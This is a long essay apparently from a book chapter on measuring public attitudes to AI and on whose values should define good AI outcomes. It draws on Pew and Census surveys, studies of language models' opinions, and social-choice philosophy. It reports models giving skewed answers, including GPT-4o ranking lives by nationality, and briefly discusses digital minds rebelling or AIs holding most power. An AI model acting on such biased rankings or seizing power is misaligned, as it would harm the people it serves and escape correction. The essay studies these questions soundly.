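In OpenAI's weekly count of users, a person who asks one question about a recipe counts the same as a person who uses ChatGPT all day at work. Most of these people pay nothing, so their use shows only that they prefer a free tool to no tool. Payment is better evidence that someone values a product, and OpenAI says it has more than 100 million paying users, or roughly one in twelve. But this figure includes accounts that employers buy for employees who may never have asked for them.

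The US Census Bureau's figures for AI use by businesses depend heavily on how it words the question. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Willison (2026) explains that the bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks in "producing goods or services." It then began asking about use in "any of its business functions," which also covers marketing and bookkeeping. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12 percent said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30 percent said yes to the new one by February 2026. Because the question changed, nobody can tell how much of that increase came from real growth in AI use.

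The later growth is easier to interpret because the wording stayed the same. By early October 2026, 40.7 percent of large firms reported using AI, compared with 21.1 percent of firms with five to nine employees. The share of all businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. On October 19, 2026, the bureau changed the wording again because of an executive order. It now asks whether firms use "Super Intelligence or SI," and adds that this used to be called AI. The new name is good evidence of what the White House wants people to think of the technology, but it doesn't show what firms think of it.

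Other surveys find much higher use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of the firms were using AI. The countries, questions and respondents all differed from those in the Census survey, so both figures could be right. A firm can also count as a user before AI matters much to it. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years.

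Some people also use AI without having looked for it, because it comes with something they wanted for other reasons, as the interlock did in a 1974 car. Search engines now put AI summaries above their ordinary results, and 60 percent of American adults say they read them. Another 10 percent aren't sure whether they do.

### Using AI and expecting harm from it

The most detailed recent figures on both AI use and opinion come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults conducted from February 17 to 23, 2026. Of these adults, 49 percent said they used chatbots, and 24 percent said they used them daily. Forty percent expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative, 16 percent expected it to be positive, and 31 percent expected equal amounts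 of both. Sixty-three percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent thought it was advancing too slowly.

Since 49 percent of adults use chatbots and 63 percent think AI is advancing too quickly, at least 12 percent must do both, which is about a quarter of chatbot users. Among adults under 30, 66 percent use chatbots and at least 61 percent think AI is moving too fast, so at least 27 percent do both, or about four in ten of the chatbot users in that age group.

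These people may not wish that AI did not exist, since someone can like a technology and want it to arrive more slowly. Another Pew question comes a little closer to measuring endorsement, through whether people say the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In a survey of 3,488 US adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 37 percent were more concerned, so concern grew over the same five years as use did.

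Most people who use chatbots think they benefit from them. In Pew's survey, 30 percent of adults say chatbots help their productivity and 5 percent say they hurt it. Only users rated the effects, so the 30 percent represents about six in ten users. Someone can find a chatbot useful and still expect AI to be bad for the country. He may think, for example, that it helps him write reports but will put his neighbors out of work. He may also use AI because his colleagues do, even if he would prefer that none of them did. Pew did not ask people what they would choose for everyone.

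Not using a chatbot isn't a clear sign of disapproval either. Among nonusers, 60 percent cited lack of interest as a major reason, more than cited privacy or accuracy, and fewer than a third cited not knowing how to use one. Someone with no interest in chatbots may object to them or may just have nothing to ask them. Only 5 percent of nonusers thought they were highly likely to start within a year.

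### When use predicts approval and when it doesn't

If use were a reliable sign of approval, the groups that use AI most would also view it most favorably, which can be checked against Gottfried and colleagues' figures. The table leaves out people who expected equal good and harm or who weren't sure.

| | Use chatbots | AI will be good for society | AI will be bad for society | AI will be good for them | AI will be bad for them |
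|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 16% | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 14% | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 17% | 39% | 26% | 30% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 18% | 38% | 24% | 28% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 15% | 35% | 17% | 28% |
| Men | 50% | 22% | 36% | 29% | 27% |
| Women | 47% | 11% | 43% | 17% | 33% |
| Lower income | 41% | 14% | 40% | 17% | 32% |
| Middle income | 49% | 16% | 42% | 22% | 32% |
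| Upper income | 66% | 23% | 33% | 34% | 24% |

Chatbot use matches people's views of AI when they are grouped by income, but it is misleading when they are grouped by age. People with high incomes use chatbots most and are the least pessimistic about AI. Adults under 30 use chatbots nearly three times as often as those over 65, but they are also the most likely to expect AI to harm society and to harm them personally.

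In 2024, 39 percent of men and 28 percent of women used chatbots. Men and women now use them about equally, but women are still half as likely as men to expect AI to be good for society.

Overall figures for AI use hide some differences in how men and women use it, though. Pew Research Center's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent of men and 20 percent of women use chatbots daily, and that 35 percent of men and 25 percent of women say chatbots help their productivity. Women may expect less benefit from AI partly because they have benefited less from it so far.

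### Values, forecasts and interests

Respondents to these surveys are rarely asked why they expect AI to be "bad for society". They may be predicting mass unemployment, which nearly everyone would dislike, or they may object to machines doing most of the work even if everyone has enough money.

Much of the disagreement seems to be about forecasts and interests. In the June survey, 71 percent of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Among adults under 30 the figure was 73 percent, up from 61 percent two years earlier, and now matches the figure for people aged 30 to 64. Young people could be more worried about themselves without having unusual values, because they have more of their working lives ahead of them and fewer have an established career to protect them.

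Income probably affects what people expect from AI in a similar way. Pew found that 34 percent of people with upper incomes expect AI to be good for them, twice the share among people with lower incomes. A plausible explanation is that well-paid people are more likely to own shares or to do work that AI makes more productive, but Pew did not ask about shares or promotions.

Employees are, surprisingly, more optimistic than employers about AI's effect on jobs. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while employees predicted a rise of 0.5 percent. These forecasts can be checked in three years, but the two groups' interests could conflict if the executives, who decide on hiring, prove right.

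Political opinions are an even clearer case. From 2024 to 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54 to 74 percent, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 percent. WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, a broadcaster's summary of several polls, suggests that this may be because a Republican president had replaced a Democratic one. Members of both parties probably changed their expectations of the people who would write the rules rather than their ideas of a good life.

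Medicine is a better place to look for differences in values. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that 60 percent of adults are uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30 percent are comfortable. Many would accept AI if a person reviewed its work. They may think AI makes too many mistakes, in which case good test results should reassure them. Or they may think a human should be responsible for a decision about someone's life, even if a machine would decide more accurately. A pollster could separate these reasons by asking whether people would still want a doctor to have the final say if the AI made half as many errors.

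Opinions of AI also vary with how it is used. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that people tend to support AI where they think it adds to what humans can do, and to distrust it where they think it replaces human judgment or threatens their rights. One respondent to a survey question about "AI" in general may be thinking of cancer scans, while another is thinking of police cameras.

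### Countries and experts

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed, according to Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2026). In Pew's 2025 international survey, half of Americans but only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI. Both are rich countries where the latest electronics are common, so the level of technology can't explain the difference.

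In 2025, Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, reported an even larger gap. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of respondents in China said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, which probably inflates the gap. People whose incomes have risen quickly alongside new technology also have a reason to expect that to continue, whatever their values.

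AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found mainly through AI conferences. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Experts know more about AI, but they also chose to work on it and tend to earn their living from it.

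Much of this gap seems to come from different forecasts. Only 39 percent of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 64 percent of the public. But similar shares of both groups, 57 percent of the experts and 55 percent of the public, wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

The people who build AI also disagree with one another. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier," and company and political leaders have taken opposing positions on how fast to develop AI. Disagreeing publicly with an employer is risky, so a signature is fairly good evidence of what the signer thinks. But the letter can't show what share of employees agree with it, because a colleague's silence is poor evidence of what they think. A new AI system is therefore weak evidence that everyone who worked on it wanted it to exist so soon.

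### Giving a survey to a language model

A language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, might seem to be a better record of a society's values than figures on how people use it. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing. Unlike an aqueduct, the model is therefore based on a great deal of what people have said about right and wrong, and researchers can give it a questionnaire.

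In 2023 Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues worked out a way to compare a language model's answers with those of real people, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys of Americans and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the percentages of people who had chosen each answer, in the country as a whole and in 60 groups defined by characteristics such as age, religion, income and party.

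Their measure takes the order of the answers into account, because "very worried" is closer to "somewhat worried" than to "not worried." For a question with N ordered answers, numbered one step apart, it can be written as

similarity = 1 − (sum of the differences between cumulative shares) / (N − 1)

A cumulative share is the share of people who chose a given answer or any answer before it. Suppose a question asks whether AI will be bad, mixed or good for society, and 50 percent of a group answer bad, 30 percent mixed and 20 percent good. The group's cumulative shares after the first two answers are 0.5 and 0.8. A model that gives the same answers probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 percent has cumulative shares of 0.2 and 0.5. The differences add up to 0.6, so the similarity is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7. A score of 1 means the model and the group match exactly.

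None of the nine models matched the American public well. The groups whose views they reflected worst included older people, widowed people and Mormons. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group helped somewhat, but did not remove the differences between groups.

Durmus and other researchers at the AI company Anthropic extended the method to other countries the same year, using 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably make its answers more like those of that language's speakers.

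### Where a model's answers come from

The training text is one source of these patterns, and it samples a society very unevenly. Henry Glassie pointed out that few people in history could write, and online text is skewed in a similar way, since a person who posts every day contributes far more of it than one who never does. The training text also includes novels, advertisements, and quotations from people the writer despises. Much of it is old, and developers decide which parts to keep. A model could therefore reproduce its training text perfectly and still misrepresent what most people think.

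After this first stage, developers usually train the model further to be helpful and to avoid certain kinds of answers, often by having people rate its replies. Santurkar and her colleagues tested models with and without such training, which let them estimate its effect. The models without it tended to be closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while those trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and richer people. One of the models trained on feedback assigned a probability of over 99 percent to approving of Joe Biden's performance as president, when Americans were deeply divided about him.

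David Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) provides more direct evidence that later training can change the answers. He gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots, and most of their answers were left of center. Models that had been through only the first stage of training scored near the center, but their answers were often incoherent, so their scores don't show that their training text was politically balanced. Rozado also trained versions of one model on modest amounts of left-wing or right-wing writing, and their test results moved in the intended directions.

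The form of a question can affect a model's answers as much as either kind of training. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner gave 43 models questions from a Census Bureau survey. Many models favored an answer because of its position or label, such as whichever was labeled A. When the researchers shuffled the answer choices to cancel this out, the models' responses came close to random.

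Random answers can look representative. In the invented example, a model that gave each of the three answers a probability of one third would have cumulative shares of 0.33 and 0.67. It would score 0.85, higher than the model that scored 0.7, despite having no consistent tendency. Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues found that models often seemed to best represent the group whose answers were most evenly spread. A high score may then depend more on how much the group's members disagree with each other than on whose writing shaped the model.

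Newer models still have this problem. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested several leading models and found that small changes in how questions were presented could greatly change which culture a model seemed to resemble. A model that resembled a culture on some questions did not reliably resemble it on others. Telling a model to answer from a particular culture's point of view had erratic effects.

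Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion the same year in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices formed more consistent rankings. But hardly anyone would defend some of these rankings. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. The models had to pick one of two options, so they could not answer that the lives were equally valuable. Even if a better question produced the same ranking, it is hard to believe that GPT-4o learned it from a society that thinks this way.

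These experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may answer more consistently. That would make it easier to find out what a model tends to say, but not where the tendency came from. Two developers could start with the same text and train their models to give opposite answers about religion or abortion. Both models would have learned from the same society's writing, so at least one would misrepresent that society.

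A finished model's answers can still be evidence about its developer. If a company's chatbot refuses to take sides on abortion however users word the question, the company probably wanted that behavior, or at least tested for it and kept it. Like the federal agency that wrote the interlock rule, the company could put its own priorities into the design, and millions of people then used the product without having agreed to those priorities.

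## Whose preferences should define a good outcome from AI

If a company wants to build society's priorities into a chatbot instead of its own, someone first has to decide whose values to include, how to find out what they are, and what to do when they conflict. People in the same society value different things. Americans disagree about whether AI will do more good than harm, and most other questions about AI would divide them too.

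In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) identifies three problems in basing an AI's behavior on people's preferences. Standing concerns whose preferences count, measurement concerns how to find out what those preferences are, and aggregation concerns how to combine them into one decision, for example by majority vote. Baum argues that designers can't leave these problems to the AI. They could build one that asks people who should have a say, but they would first have to choose whom it asks. Similarly, women in the United States and other countries first got the vote when men, who already had it, voted to give it to them.

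Baum thinks designers who follow society's views can reduce but not eliminate the influence of their own, since each of the three decisions is already an ethical one. The claim that a large crowd would judge better than the designers needs a standard for "better". If that standard is the crowd's own opinion, the argument is circular, and any other standard is one that somebody chose beforehand.

Some outcomes can still be better than others. In the game about a device that everyone uses and nobody wants, each person's payoff fell from 0 to −2, and any sensible rule would count that as a loss. People who disagree bitterly about abortion still agree that an AI shouldn't poison the water supply. And where people disagree, one side may be right, as the opponents of slavery were.

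### Thirty winners and seventy losers

Suppose a new technology makes 30 percent of people better off by 6 units and 70 percent worse off by 2, compared with a world without it. Everyone starts at the same level, and a unit means the same for each person. Whether society should accept the technology depends on the rule:

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all gains and losses | 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 2 = +0.4 per person | Accept |
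| Majority vote | 30 percent for, 70 percent against | Reject |
| Do what is best for the worst-off | The worst-off fall from 0 to −2 | Reject |

All three rules would accept the technology if each winner paid 5 units and the losers shared the money equally. The payments would average 1.5 units per person across the population (0.3 × 5), so each loser would receive about 2.14 (1.5 / 0.7). Each winner would then be ahead by 1 unit and each loser by about 0.14.

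For this to work, the winners must hand over more than three quarters of what they gained, because only a payment between about 4.67 and 6 leaves everyone ahead. The payment also has to be made. English farmers could perhaps have shared the profits from threshing machines with the laborers who lost their winter work, but that would have helped the laborers only if the farmers had actually done it. Some losses are also hard to make up for with money, and Gandhi would not have accepted payment for the loss of the self-sufficient village.

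The rules also need different information. A majority vote requires only a yes or no from each person, while adding up gains and losses requires knowing how people's stakes compare, such as whether a winner's is three times a loser's. Baum points out that this is especially difficult when people hold values they refuse to trade at all. If one person thinks heavy pollution is absolutely forbidden and another thinks the same about telling people how to drive, an AI measuring the strength of their views could find both infinitely strong.

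Voting has its own difficulty once there are more than two options. Imagine three equally large groups with these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ban the technology | Regulate it | Leave it alone |
| Group 2 | Regulate it | Leave it alone | Ban the technology |
| Group 3 | Leave it alone | Ban the technology | Regulate it |

Two groups out of three prefer a ban to regulation, two prefer regulation to leaving the technology alone, and two prefer leaving it alone to a ban. No option beats both of the others, a paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If the groups vote on two options first and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

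### The next generation gets a vote

Now suppose the shares reverse among the children, so that 70 percent gain 6 and 30 percent lose 2, with no payments in either generation.

| Who has standing | Average change | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | +0.4 | 30% | 70% |
| Second generation | +3.6 | 70% | 30% |
| Both, if equally large | +2.0 | 50% | 50% |

A majority rejects the technology if only the parents vote and accepts it if only the children vote. If both vote, they tie, though slightly more children would produce a majority in favor. The sum favors the technology in every row and the worst-off rule rejects it in every row, but even these results could change depending on why the shares reversed.

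The children may be better off because the technology gives more of them a good job, in which case their parents could agree that the change was a gain. Or the children may live much as their parents do, but like their lives better because growing up with the technology changed what they want. By the parents' standards, 70 percent of the children would then be worse off too. So whether the change counts as a gain can depend on whose standards we use to judge the same lives, as well as on whose lives we count.

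Baum thinks it matters enormously whether future people's preferences are counted, because those people could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. But nobody can survey them, so somebody living now would have to speak for them and guess at values that the decision itself might help to form.

### Present users and the present public

A company can most easily learn preferences from the people who use its product. Baum uses self-driving cars to show the problem with this approach. Their energy use per mile can vary by 13 percent depending on their programming. If the cars learn from their passengers, who usually want to arrive sooner, they may drive faster and pollute more, without counting the preferences of everyone else who breathes the air.

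About half of American adults don't use chatbots, and their preferences would have no effect on a chatbot that learned only from its users. The most frequent users might also influence it most. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter, soon picked up obscenities from a small group that kept sending them. Many others would have objected, but Tay's design gave more influence to people who talked to it more often.

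Counting the whole public would be fairer, though it isn't obvious who belongs to it. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15 and cannot vote. Some democracies also bar convicted criminals from voting. Animals can suffer from what an AI does on a farm, but they can't be surveyed. If AIs themselves ever deserve to be counted, somebody could copy one enough times to outvote humanity. An AI that followed the majority would also give people a new motive to change who is in the majority. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) warns that people could try to change society's combined values in order to change what the AI does. His most extreme examples, according to his institute's summary of the paper, are fertility policy and genocide.

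Even when everyone agrees that a person's preferences should count, what they appear to be depends on how we measure them. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. Her car would speed if it learned from her driving, but slow down if it followed her answer about how it should drive. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, meaning how much less they care about a gain or loss because it comes later. The estimated rates ran from −6 percent a year, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter at all. Some of the variation came from asking about different things, such as money and health, but much of it seems to have come from the methods.

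Chat logs offer a newer way to measure values. In the study *AI and My Values* (2026), an AI wrote a portrait of each participant's values based on their conversations with a chatbot. Participants also rated unlabeled AI answers to moral scenarios by how much each one sounded like them. When the portrait differed from the participant's own account, the researchers asked whether the AI had found a blind spot or made a mistake. There is often no way to tell, because there is no definitive record of a person's values to check against.

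Many engineers would prefer to infer people's values from their behavior. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) gives several reasons for caution. Many different sets of preferences could explain the same behavior, so inferring preferences requires an assumption about how rational people are. An AI will also have little data on how people behave in emergencies, when the right choice may matter most. People also want things that harm them, have preferences about other people's private lives, and learn to want less when they expect little.

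In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, John Tasioulas (2022) thinks these objections defeat the idea that AI should satisfy as many human preferences as possible. He argues that, under this view, if enough Roman spectators enjoyed watching lions eat Christians, their combined pleasure would outweigh the Christians' wish to live. A defender could reply that no real crowd would enjoy it that much, but the number of spectators shouldn't determine whether it is acceptable to feed people to lions.

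Preferences still matter, because an assistant that ignored what people asked for on the grounds that it knew better would be useless and alarming. But the objections show that some limits on satisfying preferences have to come from something other than the preferences themselves.

### Principles that people with different values could accept

Gabriel starts from the fact that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about morality. Even if a philosopher discovered the true moral theory, she probably couldn't prove it to everyone else, and building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them. He therefore proposes looking for principles that people could accept as fair without first agreeing about everything else.

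A good outcome could be defined by an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate. Some people believe in them because human life is sacred, others because they see them as a contract between citizen and state, and others because they work. Gabriel notes that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain arguments for them. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, such as violence, and give little guidance about what else an AI should do. Rights to health care or education would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them. The technology with 30 winners and 70 losers might not violate any widely accepted right.

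People can also agree on a word but disagree about what to do. According to an analysis Gabriel reports, 84 documents on AI ethics converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but interpreted these principles in quite different ways. Someone who thinks fairness is about unbiased procedures could approve of the technology without any payments, while someone who thinks it is also about who benefits would insist on them. The largest share of the documents came from private industry, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

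Gabriel also considers the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Without the payments, someone behind the veil would face a 30 percent chance of gaining 6 and a 70 percent chance of losing 2. The average result is a gain of 0.4, which a gambler would accept but a cautious person might not. With the payments, the average is the same but nobody loses, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly would prefer the technology with them. Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil would oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out, and might even require AI to do the most for the world's worst-off.

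This seems to me the most useful result for the example, but from the veil of ignorance we learn only what imaginary people would agree to, and philosophers disagree about how cautious to make them. Gabriel thinks powerful AI may also need the endorsement of real people, through voting and public debate. He admits that this again raises the questions of who votes, in what forum and by what rule. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be doing the same.

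### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should try to correct for people's mistakes by following humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition." This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up closer together.

The proposal would work well for disagreements that come from bad forecasts, like the one between the weaver and the merchant over the loom, but disagreements about the good life could persist however much people knew. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI act where people's extrapolated wishes converge and hold back where they conflict. He wanted the strength of a preference to count as well as the number of people who hold it. In a passage Baum quotes, he suggests that a weak and muddled preference of 60 percent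 of humanity might be countered by "a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%."

The effects of an AI holding back depend on what already exists, so holding back isn't neutral. Suppose people's extrapolated wishes about the technology stay split between the 30 percent and the 70 percent. If nobody has built it, an AI that holds back protects the 70 percent from a loss but denies the other 30 percent a gain of 6 each. If the technology is already everywhere, holding back leaves the 70 percent with their loss. People with the same wishes therefore get opposite results depending on who moved first.

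Baum doubts that thinking longer always improves people's values. The philosopher David Benatar presumably didn't start out believing that it is wrong to have children, but he reasoned his way to that conclusion, which implies that humanity should die out. Most people would say that reflection made his values worse, though Benatar could reply that they haven't reflected enough.

Somebody would also have to choose the kind of reflection. Yudkowsky hoped that imagining people growing up together would make them nicer. Baum answers that groups are prone to conformity and to favoring their own members, and that philosophers did much of their best work alone. Another worry is that we couldn't check the result. If an AI predicted that we would all want something after a thousand years of thought, we would have to trust the prediction, even though a badly built AI might make the same one.

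### Giving up preferences as the target

Yudkowsky tried to improve people's preferences before using them. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that preferences are the wrong target. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, explains that developers commonly treat a model as sharing human values if it matches people's rankings of possible answers. But a preference may be a passing whim, and a ranking doesn't record the reasons for the preference. Someone who prefers a blunt answer to a gentle one may value honesty, or may just be in a hurry.

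Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected agree on. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may emphasize care of the whole patient while doctors emphasize accurate diagnosis. An AI trained on the average of their preferences might suit neither group. But an assistant could work within principles both professions already accept, such as respecting patients' choices and avoiding harm.

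This is a sensible way to design a hospital assistant, because medicine has long debated its standards. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that advises a billion people about divorce, homework and politics, since no profession has ever done that job. Established standards can also be wrong. Doctors used to hide cancer diagnoses from patients, and an AI that had learned the norms of that time would have helped them do it.

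For the 30 winners and 70 losers, this approach means asking on what terms the losers would agree to the technology, rather than whether the total is positive. That leads naturally to the payments. But somebody still has to decide who takes part in the negotiation. Li also points out that negotiation takes time, organization and institutions, so groups that already have those may benefit most.

### Letting each community choose

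In a New Atlantis article on Amistics, Brian Boyd rejects the idea that anyone can speak for all of humanity. He argues that communities with a shared idea of the good life should make their own decisions about AI. He wants researchers to build several wise AIs, each grounded in a single tradition such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism, instead of trying to build one for everybody. A chatbot would decline to answer some moral questions until the user specified which tradition the answer should come from. Boyd imagines the Vatican, Israel and Bhutan running such projects.

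One advantage of this is that different answers could exist side by side, and people could see how each turned out. Communities can also escape collective traps that individuals can't. Boyd, a parent, observes that refusing a child a phone is much easier when the child's friends don't have one either. The Amish found something similar when they decided about telephones together.

But AI also affects people outside the community that adopts it. Suppose the 30 percent who gain from the technology all live in one town and the 70 percent who lose live in the towns around it. The first town could hold a perfect debate, vote unanimously in favor, and leave everyone else worse off. Gabriel makes a similar objection to aligning AI with each country's own principles. He compares AI to the internet. Governments have tried to adapt the internet to local rules, but its basic design still has consequences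 everywhere. He adds that some practices are oppressive even where they are popular, and that well-meaning groups with different moralities have often fought each other.

Boyd partly accepts this. He wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which no single community could achieve. He also asks what to do about decisions for which there is no coherent community, such as how ChatGPT should reason for users everywhere. He hopes federalism and stronger local communities will help, but he doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

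Community choice also leaves open whose preferences count within the community. The members of a tradition may disagree about what it requires, and a teenager who wants to leave may need advice from outside it. Community choice works best for decisions that mostly affect willing adults, such as whether a congregation uses AI to write sermons, and works badly for an AI that can harm people who had no say in building it.

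### Do our successors have to share our values?

All these proposals give people alive today a special role, if only because they would have to start the process. The economist Robin Hanson questions whether that role is justified. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that we should accept digital minds changing their cultures and values roughly as much as biological humans would have done without them, even if digital minds changed much faster.

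Joe Carlsmith, who has written a series of essays on AI and control, reconstructs Hanson's argument. People who worry about AI tend to fear future AIs far more than future humans. Hanson replies that AIs will probably resemble us more than these people think, because developers will design them to fill human roles and laws will restrain them. He also expects future humans to resemble us less than these people think. Human values have changed enormously over the centuries, and he thinks this happened mainly because of competition, chance, and economic and technological change, with careful reasoning playing little part. He considers it mere favoritism to let our great-grandchildren drift away from us but refuse AIs the same freedom.

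Hanson worries that cultures now drift in harmful directions because they face less competition and have become too alike, and he hopes that digital minds might do better. He also fears that humans who insisted on controlling digital minds would in effect be enslaving them, and that everyone would suffer if the minds later rebelled.

Hanson argues, in part, that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't manage to fix the future's values to match theirs, so perhaps we should not fix our successors' values either. Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test, because nearly anyone is glad that the process that created them didn't create somebody with other values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximize suffering, they would be glad of this too.

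Carlsmith's test is whether the Greeks would be glad about how we turned out, if they could think it over with full information. Aristotle defended slavery, but if we could explain to him why it was wrong and he came to agree, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning drove most of the change in values. If the Greeks would still be horrified after hearing all our arguments, this case gives them no reason to welcome us, and it gives us no reason to welcome successors who would horrify us in the same way.

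Carlsmith also thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AIs that fit into the human economy will share human values. AIs could fit in without sharing those values, just as drivers of 1974 cars could buckle up without caring about safety. Laws that protect people from AIs may also stop working if the AIs hold most of the power.

Still, if human values were going to drift until the future was worthless by our standards, anyone who cared about the future would have a reason to steer the values of our descendants as well as those of AIs. Carlsmith says this needn't mean freezing today's opinions, since we could leave room for changes we would endorse on reflection. But he is uneasy about anyone trying to control what later people value.

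Hanson is right that coming first doesn't give us authority over everyone who comes later. Carlsmith is also right that later generations' approval can't settle whether an outcome is good, particularly if the technology they approve of helped to produce that approval. In the example with two generations, the children's 70 percent majority is good evidence that the technology suits the children, but not that their parents had reason to want such children.

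### Asking people

Some researchers have tried to find out what people want from AI in more depth than a poll allows. In an early trial, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) tested the "moral graph" on a representative sample of 500 Americans. It used three deliberately divisive questions that someone might put to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do.

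A chatbot first asked each participant what ChatGPT should take into account when answering. It then asked about choices the participant had made and what had mattered in them. One woman began by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want. After more questions, she explained that reading the Bible helped her stay on the right path and feel confident in her decisions. The chatbot turned answers like these into a "values card," a short description of what someone pays attention to when choosing well, which the participant could correct.

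Participants then saw pairs of cards and said which value was wiser for the situation. The researchers counted a value as wiser if someone who had learned to choose by it would no longer need the old one, because it captured what had really mattered about the old value or balanced that value against something else. The graph links the cards according to these judgments. The researchers didn't want to average people's values or pick the most popular ones, because they thought this would ignore differences in people's circumstances and throw away what some had learned from experience.

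Afterward, 89.1 percent of participants felt that the process had represented them well, and 89 percent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Values held by people with relevant experience often ranked highest. On abortion, these included values from women who had sought advice about an abortion, though nobody had told participants to treat these women as experts.

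These results are encouraging for such divisive questions, but they measure how people felt about a procedure. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later work, so participants did not judge how such a model would behave. A language model also conducted the interviews and wrote the cards, and people may readily approve a flattering summary of themselves. The method deliberately turns slogans such as "abortion is murder" into more personal values. This makes disagreement less heated, but someone who holds exactly that view may feel that the procedure left it out.

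Boyd calls the moral graph probably the best proposal so far for including everyone, but objects that whoever frames the choices still has the power. In one demonstration, a parent told a chatbot that used values cards that his son hated taking Ritalin and was bored at school. The chatbot suggested that he talk to the doctor and think about what a good school day would look like for the boy. Boyd might have told another father to take his son out of the school, and he doubts that OpenAI, which helped pay for the research, would risk letting ChatGPT give that advice.

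The researchers acknowledge that their method isn't well suited to conflicts in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. The technology with 30 winners and 70 losers is such a conflict until somebody arranges the payments. The 70 losers would find no reason to accept a loss of 2 in a card about balance or compassion.

In an earlier experiment, Collective Constitutional AI (2023), members of the public proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that many of the resulting statements were too vague to guide it. One was that the AI should be fun, and another was that it should not give advice, which would rule out most of what people use chatbots for.

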